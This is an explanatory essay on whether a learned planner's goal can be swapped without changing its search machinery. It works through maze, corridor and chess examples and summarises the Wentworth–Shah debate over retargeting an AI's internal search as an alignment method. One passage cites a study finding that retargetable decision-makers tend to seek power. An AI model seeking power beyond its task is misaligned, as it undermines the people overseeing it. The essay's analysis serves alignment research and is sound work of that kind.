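# Retargetability: can a learned planner be pointed at a new goal?

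## What it means to point a planner at a new goal

Retargetability is the degree to which one can change a planning system's goal without changing the part that finds plans. In a hand-written program, one can usually judge this by reading the code to see whether the goal is specified separately. This is harder with a neural network trained to solve mazes or play chess, because nobody wrote its planning part and nobody knows in advance whether its goal is represented separately or throughout the network. Some AI safety researchers have proposed retargetability as the property that distinguishes general-purpose search from skill at a single task.

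### One maze, two programs

Suppose a ten-by-ten maze has no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares. The exit is in the top-right corner.

The first program is a path-finder. Given a start square and an end square, it searches the squares one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on, recording for each square the one before it. When it reaches the end square, it follows these records back to find the route. The second program is a table of 99 arrows, one for every square except the exit, each pointing to the next square on the way out. A walker looks up the current square, takes the step and looks up again. As long as the exit stays where it is, both programs give the same route out from any given square.

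If the exit moves to the bottom-left corner, the path-finder takes the new end square as input and returns the new route, without any change to its code. The table still sends every walker to the top-right corner, with no wrong turns on the way there. If the new exit were instead in a corridor that many routes share, some of those walkers would cross it by accident.

Both programs supply a policy, which is any rule that gives an action for each situation, however the rule works. Planning means choosing a course of action by considering situations that have not happened yet. Search is computation that finds a plan by developing and comparing complete or partial candidates when a decision is needed. The path-finder searches while the walker waits. The table does not search, because someone did the planning earlier and wrote down the results. Such stored work is usually called "amortized".

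We can also fill the squares with numbers. If each step gives a reward of −1, we can write in every square the total reward a walker can expect from there to the exit. The exit gets 0, the squares beside it get −1, and the squares one step further away get −2. These numbers form a value function, which gives the future reward expected from each situation, for one particular reward and one way of acting. A walker who always steps to the neighbour with the highest number will follow the same path as the arrows, and will end up at the old exit for the same reason.

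Such numbers can also guide a search. A heuristic is a rule or estimate used to choose which possibilities a search examines first or skips. A\*, a standard path-search algorithm, examines squares in order of the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps remaining. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, give the classical guarantee that A\* returns a shortest path if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. Straight-line distance is such an estimate. The program computes it from the end square, so it changes when the end square moves.

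A learned estimate may or may not do the same. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes networks that take both the situation *s* and the goal *g* and return an estimate *h*(*s*, *g*). Training pushes this estimate towards 0 if *s* already satisfies *g*. Otherwise, it adds each available step's cost to the estimate from the situation that step leads to, and pushes *h*(*s*, *g*) towards the lowest of these sums. A network trained for only one exit would compute *h*(*s*), which has no input for a new goal.

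A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns during training, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes afresh for each input. The weights of a network trained on mazes might encode something like the path-finder, something like the table, or a mixture with no good name, and it may not be possible to tell which from its moves in the training mazes.

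### The test

The planning machinery, *M*, is the part of a system that turns a situation *s* and a goal *g* into a plan, *M*(*s*, *g*). Retargeting means replacing the system's current goal, *g*₀, with another goal, *g*₁, while leaving *M* unchanged. The system passes the test for *g*₁ if it then pursues *g*₁ about as competently as it pursued *g*₀, from a range of starting situations. Those situations must include some where the two goals call for different moves, or the accidental crossings in the maze would count as successes. A system can pass for some new goals and fail for others, so a claim that it is retargetable is incomplete without a specified range of goals.

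The essay *The ground of optimization* gives an earlier definition with a different emphasis, for physical systems that tend towards a small set of target states from many starting points and despite disturbances. It calls such a system retargetable if a microscopic change is enough to give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase qualifies, because one can overwrite the few memory registers that hold the vase's destination. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley generally does not. A tree is an intermediate case, because making it grow leaves of another shape would require altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

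The size of the change is a useful clue, but the table of arrows shows that it isn't enough. In a maze without loops, most of the arrows stay correct when the exit moves. Only those along the corridor between the old exit and the new one need redrawing, so if the exits are twelve steps apart, twelve new arrows are enough. But whoever redraws them must already know the corridor, which means that person has done the planning and the table only stores the result. A fair test therefore also requires that the change specify the new goal without supplying the route to it.

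### Three places to change the goal

The most obvious place to change the goal is the input. We can give the path-finder a different end square, or give a network a picture of the same maze with the exit moved. "Held fixed" here means that the weights don't change after training and nobody intervenes while the network runs. The activations still change, because they depend on the input.

It is hard to know which part of the input specifies a planner's goal. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A model is trained with rewards for reaching the end of small mazes, each of which has a green arrow at its end. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, a capable model might go to the end or to the arrow, and its behavior in training would not show which. Moving the arrow changes the goal of a model that seeks the arrow, but not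 of one that seeks the end of the maze.

An experimenter can also leave the input alone and overwrite some of the network's activations while it runs. The weights again stay fixed, and the rest of the computation runs as usual on the edited activations. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partly redirected a trained maze agent this way in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In such cases, the experimenter must rule out the possibility that the edit left the goal unchanged and instead pushed the network directly into a move or changed how it represents the walls.

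The weights are the most awkward place to change the goal, because in a trained network they hold the planning machinery as well as whatever represents the goal. To keep the machinery fixed, one must edit only the weights that determine which outcome the system pursues. This is possible only if those weights can be found and do nothing else. Isolating the goal is trivial in the robot with the vase, but may be most of the work in a trained network. Retraining the whole network on a new goal does not count as retargeting, since it may rebuild the machinery too. If it did count, even the table of arrows would be retargetable, because its author could rewrite it to lead to any exit.

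The blog post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes making AI systems safe by finding the search process inside them and retargeting it, either by rewiring it or by setting its input state. This covers both internal routes, which can differ a good deal in practice. An edit to activations lasts for one run unless someone repeats it, but an edit to weights stays and has an effect whenever the network uses those weights.

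### Goal instances and goal kinds

A new goal can be either a new goal kind or a new goal instance. A goal kind is a type of goal, such as reaching a square, avoiding a square or collecting keys. A goal instance is one specific goal of a given kind, such as reaching the bottom-left corner.

The path-finder can find a route to any reachable square in the maze. It can't accept goals such as "stay as far as possible from this square" or "collect these three keys and then leave". A programmer could get the keys by calling the path-finder once for each leg of the trip, but somebody would have to choose the order of the keys. Choosing the order is also planning, and the path-finder can't do it.

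Whether a new goal counts as a new instance or a new kind depends partly on how one describes the system. In the equations for DeepXube, a goal is a set of states, and the search succeeds when it reaches any of them. This allows far more goals than a single end square does, but each is still something to reach. For a planner that accepts any rule for scoring whole routes, avoiding a square and collecting keys would be two instances of one kind. This is another reason to state the range of goals.

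Many disputes about retargetability depend on whether a "new goal" can be a new instance of the trained goal or must be a different kind of goal. One person may call a maze network retargetable because it follows the exit wherever the exit goes, while another denies it because no edit has ever made the network avoid an exit. The two may agree on every fact. Success on new instances is also much weaker evidence of general-purpose search than success on new kinds of goal, since training on many exits can teach a network to handle exits in general and nothing else.

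### Why an explicit objective looks replaceable

The idea that one could replace a learned system's goal owes much to a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the search for a way to do so took place when the cap was designed, not inside the cap.

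By this definition the path-finder is an optimizer, or close to one, and the table is not. Hubinger and colleagues say that a table-like model, which learns the right output separately for every input, will never be an optimizer, however good its outputs are.

The definition does not include retargeting but comes close to implying it. If a search scores candidates against an objective that is a distinct part of the system, someone could replace the objective without changing the search, which would then rank the same candidates by the new objective. This inference is safest for what Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization, in which programmers write the search by hand and the learned part supplies only the objective, so the whole learned part can be replaced. In a network that has learned both the search and the objective, the inference also assumes that the objective is stored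 separately and that the rest of the system has not adapted to the old one, and neither is guaranteed by the objective being "explicitly represented".

The definition is also imprecise. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. *Searching for Search*, a later essay that starts from their definition, finds a similar problem with "search". There are clear examples of search, but what the word covers is no longer obvious once one tries to describe the whole class of computation they belong to.

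### Passing without search, and searching without passing

Passing the test and using search can fail to coincide in two ways. First, a system may pass without searching. The table of arrows failed because it served only one exit. With a table for each of the 100 possible exits, 9,900 arrows in all, a walker can look up the right arrow for any of them. Some real route planners work this way. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) describes Compressed Path Databases, which store at every junction the first move of the shortest path to every other junction. To answer a query, the program looks up the destination, takes the stored move and repeats the lookup at the next junction. The storage needed grows with the square of the number of junctions, so the designers compress the data by grouping destinations that share a first move into rectangles. The system passes the test for every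 destination on the map without comparing routes during the query.

Second, a system may search and still fail. If A* has the new exit as its end square but still uses estimates that training fitted to the old exit, it will search the wrong part of the maze first. It will eventually reach the new exit, because the maze has only 100 squares, but in a maze with loops it may return a longer route than necessary. If the number of squares it may examine is limited, it could well return no route.

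Large problems always have such a limit. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics specialized for winning. The commenter argued that if the goal were instead to maximize the largest number of pawns Stockfish ever has on the board, the search procedure could take the new goal, but the heuristics for which moves to examine would be worthless, and one would probably have to recompute the whole stored endgame table. The commenter reported no test of this. The example also changes the kind of goal, which is a harder change to handle than moving an exit.

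## The argument that general-purpose search must be retargetable

The argument that general-purpose search must be retargetable comes mainly from two posts that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published in August 2022. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposed redirecting the search inside an AI system. Many readers pictured search differently than he did, so five days later he explained his own view in *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*.

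### A definition by input and output

Many of the readers who doubted the proposal thought of search as generating complete candidate plans, throwing out the bad ones and repeating. Wentworth calls this "babble and prune" and thinks people mostly don't plan that way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store has many shops to choose from but little free time, so she first looks for a gap in her calendar and then picks a shop near where she will be. Then she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, which moves the trip to the end of the day. Each of these thoughts rules out a large class of trips without describing any trip in full.

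Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its input and output, as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. In terms of *M*(*s*, *g*), *g* must be able to vary over a broad class of goals, and the plan must do well on whichever *g* is given. The class need not include every possible problem, since many have no known fast method. The definition covers only planning. Gathering information, updating beliefs and carrying out the plan are separate abilities.

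Retargetability is built into this definition of general-purpose search, because anything that accepts many goals can be given another one. No discovery about a neural network could show that general-purpose search, in this sense, is not retargetable, because a network that could not take new goals would not meet the definition.

The definition also leaves open how the process works. For Wentworth, evaluating a plan's consequences is a way to check that a search does its job, but the search itself need not evaluate them. A table with arrows for all 100 exits of the maze would qualify, if 100 exits make a broad enough range. A\* with estimates fitted to a single exit might not, although it compares partial routes while the walker waits. So Wentworth's term covers a different set of systems than "search" does when it names a kind of computation.

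Retargetability in a looser sense is even more common. Roughly, a decision rule is retargetable in this sense if changing its parameters can change which outcomes it selects, which requires no planning. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines models of decision-making ranging from optimal to random choice and finds that many of them are retargetable in this way.

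Wentworth's further claim, that training tends to produce general-purpose search, could turn out to be false. He supports it with arguments about subproblems and compression, and with an account of where heuristics come from.

### Subproblems as new goals

To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. This is another route-finding problem, so the same process can solve it with Sacramento as the destination. A process that calls itself in this way must accept destinations other than the one its user asked for. Wentworth argues that this kind of recursion is useful in so many tasks that training will favour a process that can do it.

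*Searching for Search* extends the argument to systems that only ever have one final goal. Retargetability is still useful to such a system if it splits its problem into parts with their own targets. The paper suggests looking inside networks for two modules, one that searches for whatever target it receives and another that supplies the target.

However, not every way of splitting a problem changes the goal. We can write the split through an intermediate point *m* as

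plan(*s*, *g*) = plan(*s*, *m*), then plan(*m*, *g*).

The first half has a new goal, *m*, while the second half keeps the old goal and has a new starting point. If *m* is only one step away, the first half needs no planning, and the rule becomes "take a step, then plan for *g* from there". A program can apply this rule repeatedly while pursuing only *g*. Chess programs that look ahead do this when they examine the position after each possible move, since the aim is still to win. Even A\*, which Wentworth uses as an example, finds routes to intermediate cities by extending partial routes, while still estimating the distance to the final destination. Recursion therefore supports retargetability only where a system sets intermediate goals, which many good search methods don't do.

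If a search recursively sets itself subgoals, the argument shows only that it must be retargetable across the subgoals its tasks produce. A maze network that aims for one junction after another must be able to aim for many different squares, but these goals are all of the same kind. The network doesn't need to handle a goal like "avoid this square", because that never comes up as a step on the way to the exit.

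As an example of varied work, Wentworth describes the job of a man called Benito, who had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. A system trained on work like this would encounter many kinds of subgoals, so the argument from recursion is much stronger for a general assistant than for a network that solves mazes.

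### When compression favours a planner

Wentworth's second argument is that training favours compact solutions. If a policy needs only a few of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value, so more settings of the whole network produce that policy and training is more likely to find one. A compact system that must handle many different problems will tend to use a few general parts rather than many specialized ones. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued in 2019 that a learned search can serve as a compressed form of a long list of correct answers.

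We can check the argument on the ten-by-ten maze. Each arrow has four possible directions, which takes 2 bits, so the table of 99 arrows for one exit takes 198 bits. The path-finder needs a program and a map of the walls. A wall could stand in any of 180 places between neighbouring squares, so the map takes up to 180 bits. If the program takes 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits, the path-finder is about thirteen times the size of the table, so compression favours the table for one maze and one exit.

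If the exit can be on any of the 100 squares, the tables grow to 19,800 bits, while the path-finder stays at about 2,580 bits and needs only an extra input for the exit. Compression now strongly favours the path-finder.

Suppose instead that the maze changes every time but the exit is always in the top-right corner. A table of routes for every possible maze would be enormous, so compression again favours a program that works out the route. But the top-right corner can be built into this program, and nothing in training rewards it for accepting other exits as input. In hand-written code, one could find the corner's coordinates and change them, but a network might not store them in one place.

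Wentworth's argument needs variety in the mazes, which favours search, and variety in the exits, which favours retargetability, unless the system gets the second kind from its own subgoals. He assumes that the system meets a wide variety of problems in training, which is reasonable for a general assistant but false for many of the networks whose internals researchers have studied.

A short program can also take a long time to run. *Searching for Search* raises this problem for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take. The layers also usually have separate weights, so if a search needs the same subroutine at five points in the stack, the network must learn it five times, which removes much of the benefit of recursion. These limits apply to a single pass through the network. A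 model that writes out its reasoning runs the same weights again for every word, so it can reuse what it has learned.

### Heuristics from relaxed problems

Efficient search needs heuristics, which seem to be specialized. For example, a short distance to the destination is a good guide for a driver but doesn't help someone moderate an online debate. If every new goal required learning new heuristics, a search could accept a new goal and still be useless for pursuing it. Wentworth replies that general methods for producing heuristics exist, and that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal.

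The method he describes is problem relaxation:

1. Start with a problem that has several constraints.
2. Ignore some of the constraints.
3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
4. Use its solution to guide the search on the full problem.

In a maze, the constraints to ignore are the walls. Without them, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line. From the bottom-left square of the ten-by-ten maze to the exit in the top-right corner, the line runs nine squares across and nine up, so its length is √(9² + 9²), or about 12.7. The search first tries the directions that shorten this distance. Removing the walls leaves every existing route open, so it can never make the shortest route longer. The straight-line distance therefore never exceeds the true distance, as the guarantee for A\* requires.

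If the exit moves to the bottom-right corner, the same calculation gives 9, without any retraining. The method can also handle some new kinds of goal. For "collect these three keys and then leave", there are six possible orders for the keys. If we ignore the walls, the length of each route is the sum of four straight-line distances, and the shortest of the six routes is a usable estimate for the full problem. The old formula only gives the distance to a single exit, so we get this estimate by reapplying the method that produced that formula.

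Wentworth's second point is that many heuristics are useful for almost any goal in the same environment. For example, someone with little free time can plan more easily if she chooses a time first, whether she is planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Wentworth's explanation is that problems in the same environment share constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and limited money, and a few of these tend to be the bottleneck whatever the goal is. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a long journey, which will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport whatever the destination. Stored solutions to such common subproblems also speed up the search for many goals, though Wentworth does not count them as heuristics.

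Both points are correct about the examples, but the straight-line heuristic can be retargeted only because it takes the exit as an input. A network trained on a single exit could learn the straight-line distances to that exit without learning the formula that computes them.

A learned planner would often do better with heuristics specific to one goal. Straight-line distance is a poor guide in a maze with many dead ends, since a corridor can end one square short of the exit. Stored true distances to the exit would lead the search directly there. As Wentworth claims, problem relaxation proves that general heuristics are possible. Whether training would produce them rather than sharper heuristics for one goal is a separate question, which became the main disagreement about his alignment proposal.

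### The proposal to retarget a search

AI alignment researchers often divide their problem in two. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a system to pursue, and inner alignment is the problem of making the trained system pursue that goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed solving the inner problem directly. With good enough tools for interpretability, or working out what a network's internal parts do, researchers would find the system's search process and its concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends. They would then make that concept the goal of the search.

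The proposal rests on two assumptions. One is that the system has developed a general-purpose search, for which Wentworth relies on the argument of Hubinger and colleagues. The other is that it has an internal concept of the target, for which he relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Pragmascope Idea* breaks this hypothesis into three claims:

- Distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through small summaries. A driver ten kilometres from an accident needs to know that the road is closed, and not where each piece of glass fell.
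- Many kinds of learning system come to use the same summaries.
- These summaries match things that people recognize and have concepts for.

The discussion under *The Pragmascope Idea* offers modest evidence. A first experiment, on networks that classify handwritten digits, did not show the expected effect because a handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated the results. A second experiment compared two separately trained networks that generate images. When both produced roughly the same image, the ways it could vary were also roughly the same in each network. The experimenter described this testing as rough, and similarity in how a picture can vary is only weak evidence that networks would represent a user's intentions similarly.

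Even if the concept exists, it may not be in a form that the search can use. *Searching for Search* notes that A\* takes a location as its target, while Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, takes a function that scores positions. Nobody knows what form a target takes in a learned search. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, assumes that the target resembles a utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome. If so, retargeting means replacing calls to the scoring component with calls to a representation of the user's values.

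Wentworth himself listed several difficulties. One would probably have to write the target in the system's internal terms rather than find it ready-made. Retargeting might have to begin during training, when the search is only half formed, and be repeated as training continues. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also suggested that a system with no retargetable search may not be very dangerous. This is reassuring only if dangerous capability requires such a search, which he did not argue for.

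In *The Plan* (2025), an update from the end of that year, his research plan still ends with finding a good target among an AI's concepts and retargeting the search.

### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the method was a baseline worth considering, but he expected its assumption about search to be false for the systems that matter. He thought retargetable search was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. He also preferred methods that still do some good when interpretability tools are poor. In debate, for example, where two AI systems argue before a judge, one could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody can find the other's search process.

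His main objection was about computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in producing those plans, so changing how the system chooses among them may achieve little.

*Searching for Search* counts finding one solution among 2<sup>*N*</sup> candidates as *N* bits of optimization. If only one plan in 10¹⁰⁰ is good enough, finding it takes about 332 bits. Choosing the best of a million plans supplies about 20 of them, so the other 312 must come from whatever process narrowed the possibilities down to that million. If that process still proposes plans for the old goal, a final comparison using the new goal will select the least bad of a million unsuitable plans.

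Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be treating search as brute force. Shah said he also had A\* in mind, and that retargeting A\* means changing its heuristic as well as its goal. He expected heuristics to become more specialized as systems became more powerful. Wentworth answered by pointing to problem relaxation and to heuristics that depend on the environment rather than the goal. In terms of the calculation, the two agreed that most of the 332 bits come from narrowing, but disagreed about how much of the narrowing depends on the goal. The calendar and the walls of a maze can rule out many plans for any goal. How much they rule out compared with goal-specific knowledge is an empirical question, and neither had measurements.

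Shah then described two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. In the first, the whole system is a search with a single built-in goal. Shah saw no reason for its heuristics to be general, because training would make the search more efficient by fitting them to that goal. In the second, one part of the system formulates subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine. The part that formulates subgoals would then need to be aligned, and retargeting the subroutine would not obviously align it.

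Wentworth said he was imagining roughly the second design, in which much of the work of forming subgoals and heuristics happens inside the search. Shah asked whether the idea was to replace the part that chooses goals with a fixed concept, and if so, why training had not already done this with a concept of reward. Wentworth replied that the search must stay free to call itself on subproblems, and that one should retarget only the "outermost call", the first one, from which all the others follow.

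This answers the objection to the second design if there is an outermost call. A program that receives a task and breaks it down has one, but a system that moves between several standing concerns, with no single task above them, may not. Shah and Wentworth disagreed about people for a similar reason. Shah doubted that one could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought that one basically could, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal human, because most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits and rarely use their general search.

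Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly have the design with an outermost call, and he saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail there. He had not considered the recursive part when he first commented. He was still unsure where the system's concepts would be in such a design, and expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role. His reply to the first design stands, and the exchange doesn't show which of the two designs training is likely to produce.

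Later in the thread, the commenter who had raised the chess engine argued that specialized heuristics multiply a system's speed, so a fully general method would fall far behind. Others replied that AI systems able to do almost anything must by definition generalize well, and that these are the ones to worry about. The commenter answered that general ability can still be very uneven, since humans are general yet find it easier to climb mountains than to play Go. If so, a system might be successfully retargeted but pursue its new goal much less well than its old one. This would matter most if it had to compete with systems that had not been retargeted.

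### How much may change

The discussion assumes that one can tell a planner with a new goal from a new planner. One researcher who found it sensible to define an optimizer as a retargetable search process was still unsure where to draw this line. Suppose a transformer contains a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation) that reduces errors by gradient descent. Some prompts make it reduce the sum of absolute errors, others the sum of squared errors, and others the largest single error. Is that enough to make it retargetable? What if no prompt can change which of these it reduces, but changing a parameter inside the network can? How much of the circuit may change before it becomes a different circuit? The researcher suspected there may be no clear cutoff, as with other terms in the field such as "agent".

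The mathematics of the example shows why the question is hard. Gradient descent repeatedly applies the rule

*x* ← *x* − *η*∇*L*(*x*),

where *L* is the measure of error, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest and *η* sets the size of the step. For the sum of squares, each error *e* contributes 2*e* to the correction. For absolute errors it contributes only its sign, plus or minus one. For the largest error, all the others contribute nothing. So a circuit built for one measure needs different parts to compute the correction for another. If those parts belong to the goal, the circuit is retargetable, but the only machinery left to hold fixed is a multiplication and a subtraction. If they belong to the machinery, changing them builds a new planner. A circuit that could work out ∇*L* for any *L* it received would avoid the problem, because only *L* would have to change.

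A commenter on *The Pragmascope Idea* proposed an experiment to measure how much of an optimizer a network is. The commenter defined a network's goal as the smallest set of parameters that, when changed, makes it optimize something meaningfully different without losing any capability. A lookup table would need changes to most of its parameters, an ideal optimizer with one explicit objective would need very few, and a system of many heuristics would fall somewhere between. The fraction of parameters that must change would then roughly measure how much of an optimizer the system is.

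The table of arrows is a counterexample to the definition as it stands, because changing twelve of its 99 arrows can be enough to redirect it. We can repair the definition by choosing the set of parameters first, then counting the goals that can be reached by changing only those parameters. For the path-finder, the two coordinates of the end square are enough to reach every exit. For the table, the set would have to include nearly all the arrows, leaving out only those in dead ends, where there is just one way to go.

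The smallest set of parameters may also represent something other than a goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will heat a room to 22 if someone turns the dial up to 22 or makes the sensor read two degrees too low. Both changes are small, and the thermostat works equally well after either. But the sensor change is a belief edit, since the target is still 20 and only the reading is wrong. Telling the two changes apart requires knowing what the parameters represent, which the definition was meant to help us find out.

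Counting the parameters a change alters can also be a misleading way to measure its size. In reply to the proposal, someone argued that a conceptually small change may not be confined to a few neurons, since some methods for editing networks make low-rank updates instead. The simplest such update multiplies each number in one list by each number in another and adds the results to a grid of weights. In a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, it can alter all million weights, although 2,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

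*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) tried to find a small group of "goal weights" in a trained agent. *Trying to isolate objectives* suggests training a model on one reward until it understands its environment well, then training it on a second reward in the hope of isolating the weights that hold the objective. But the second round of training would also change any heuristics the model had fitted to the first reward, so the changed weights could include a lot of planning machinery as well as the goal.

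## How learned value functions tie a planner to one goal

Shah's main worry was that training would fit a search's heuristics to one goal. Simple algebra shows how this happens with a learned value function, a common heuristic. Even if a planner has a correct map, receives the new goal and compares its options without error, its stored values can lead it away from that goal.

### Why the reward is in every value

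The Bellman equation gives the value of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it. If each action has one known result, the equation is

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γV*(*s*′)].

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The discount *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The max means the agent takes the action with the highest total. A method called value iteration can find the values by starting with guesses and applying the equation to every situation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

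Since *V*(*s*′) obeys the same equation, we can substitute for it, then for the value after that, and so on. This gives

*V*(*s*) = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and the rest are the rewards along the best route from *s*. Every value is therefore a sum of rewards for one particular goal. The goal also determines which route is best, and so which rewards are in the sum. But the program stores only the total. A value of 0.81 doesn't reveal which rewards produced it, so nobody can take the old goal out of it and put in a new one. (A method called successor features gets around this for some goals by storing predictions separately from the reward.)

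### A corridor with stale values

Suppose a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with the goal at square 5. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk, every other step gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. Square 4 is one step from the goal, so its value is 1. Square 3 has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, square 2 has 0.81 and square 1 has 0.729. Square 5 has a value of 0 because no reward follows arrival.

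We now move the goal to square 1. Arriving there gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk, while square 5 becomes an ordinary square. The planner receives the new reward rule but keeps its old values.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value (goal at 5) | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct value (goal at 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The planner examines every sequence of *D* moves and gives each the score

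*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + … + *γ*<sup>*D*−1</sup>*r*<sub>*D*−1</sub> + *γ*<sup>*D*</sup>*V*(*s*<sub>*D*</sub>),

which is the reward collected on the way plus the discounted stored value of the square where the sequence ends. If a sequence reaches the goal, the score stops there. The planner takes the first step of the best sequence and then starts again. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the same formula for TD-MPC2, a leading method for controlling simulated robots.

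With *D* = 1, a planner on square 3 scores a step left at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and a step right at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it goes right, away from the new goal. On square 4, a step right scores 0 because square 5 has a stored value of 0, while a step left scores 0.81. The planner therefore returns to square 3 and keeps moving between these two squares forever.

With *D* = 2, two steps left from square 3 reach the new goal and score 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The best alternative ends back on square 3 and scores 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the planner goes left and reaches the goal on its second move.

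In general, suppose the new goal is *d* moves away. If *d* is greater than *D*, no sequence reaches the goal, so the new reward doesn't enter any of the scores, and the planner moves exactly as it would without a goal at square 1. If *d* is at most *D*, the direct route scores *γ*<sup>*d*−1</sup>. A sequence that misses the goal scores at most *γ*<sup>*D*</sup>, because no stored value exceeds 1. Since *d* − 1 is smaller than *D*, the direct route always scores higher. The same is true after each step, because the goal is then closer. The planner therefore pursues the new goal only if the goal lies within its lookahead.

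The planner may still get within range of the goal by accident. From square 4 with *D* = 2, going to square 3 and back scores the same as going to square 5 and back. If the planner happens to break this tie by moving to square 3, it will find the goal from there.

One of two ways to repair the planner is to recompute the values, which takes only two rounds of value iteration in this corridor. A planner that recomputes them itself whenever it receives a goal passes the retargetability test. If someone else has to retrain the values, that person does the same job as the author who redraws the table of arrows.

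The other repair is to look further ahead. With *D* = 4 the planner can reach the goal from any square in the corridor, but in larger problems the amount of search needed grows very quickly. Chang and colleagues give the example of a chain in which one of ten actions leads onward and the others lead to a dead end. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the way forward over three moves, but only about one chance in ten million over ten moves. A planner with accurate values could follow this chain without searching, but one with a new goal and old values can't. Chang and colleagues also note that methods of this type often look only three steps ahead.

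### Direct and amortized optimization

The corridor planner combines direct and amortized optimization, a distinction AI researcher Beren Millidge drew in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer computes its response when it makes a decision, as a search does, while an amortized optimizer only evaluates a function it learned in training. In the corridor, a planner with *D* = 4 doesn't need its stored values, but one with *D* = 1 depends on them almost everywhere.

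A direct optimizer scores its options against the reward at each decision, so a new reward can change its next move. An amortized optimizer uses the reward only during training, to update a learned function. Changing the reward afterwards does not change that function.

Most strong planning systems are hybrids in which a search uses a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a learned value function to estimate how good the position is at the end of each line. Millidge's examples are AlphaGo, which plays Go, and EfficientZero, which plays Atari games. He expected advanced AI to be mostly amortized, meaning that it relies on stored answers, because these take much less compute to use, though he was highly uncertain. If he is right, changing only the search's goal would leave most of the system's skill directed at the old goal.

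### Chess engines

In chess the only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Since the opponent moves next, the Bellman equation becomes

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [−*V*(*s*′)].

An endgame table stores the exact result for every position with few pieces. For other positions, a chess engine such as Stockfish uses a neural network to estimate the likely result. The search would work with any other score at the end of a line of moves, but the network and the tables are useful only for winning.

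A commenter on Wentworth's proposal suggested a pawn goal for Stockfish. Taken literally, the goal is trivial, since a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain more. Having as many pawns as possible after move 40 would require planning. At move 10, this goal is sixty half-moves away (a half-move is one move by one player). With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 sequences of four half-moves and about 656 billion of eight. Engines search much deeper than eight half-moves only by skipping most sequences, and they choose which to skip using rules tuned for winning.

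With its old network, the engine would still give up three pawns for a winning attack unless it could look ahead all the way to move 40. If we replaced the network with a count of pawns at the end of each line, the engine would avoid losing pawns within its lookahead, but it couldn't tell which positions would lose pawns later. The commenter thought that learning this would probably take an entirely parallel training process. Equally good heuristics for the new goal may not even exist.

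One reply was that inefficient retargeting may be enough. It argued that if researchers had interpretability tools that could retarget one AI system, they could probably retarget all the relevant ones. These systems would pursue human values less efficiently than their old goals, but well enough. The commenter answered that even moderate competition makes efficiency important, and expected the difference in efficiency to be like that between an older machine-learning method and the one that trains today's networks.

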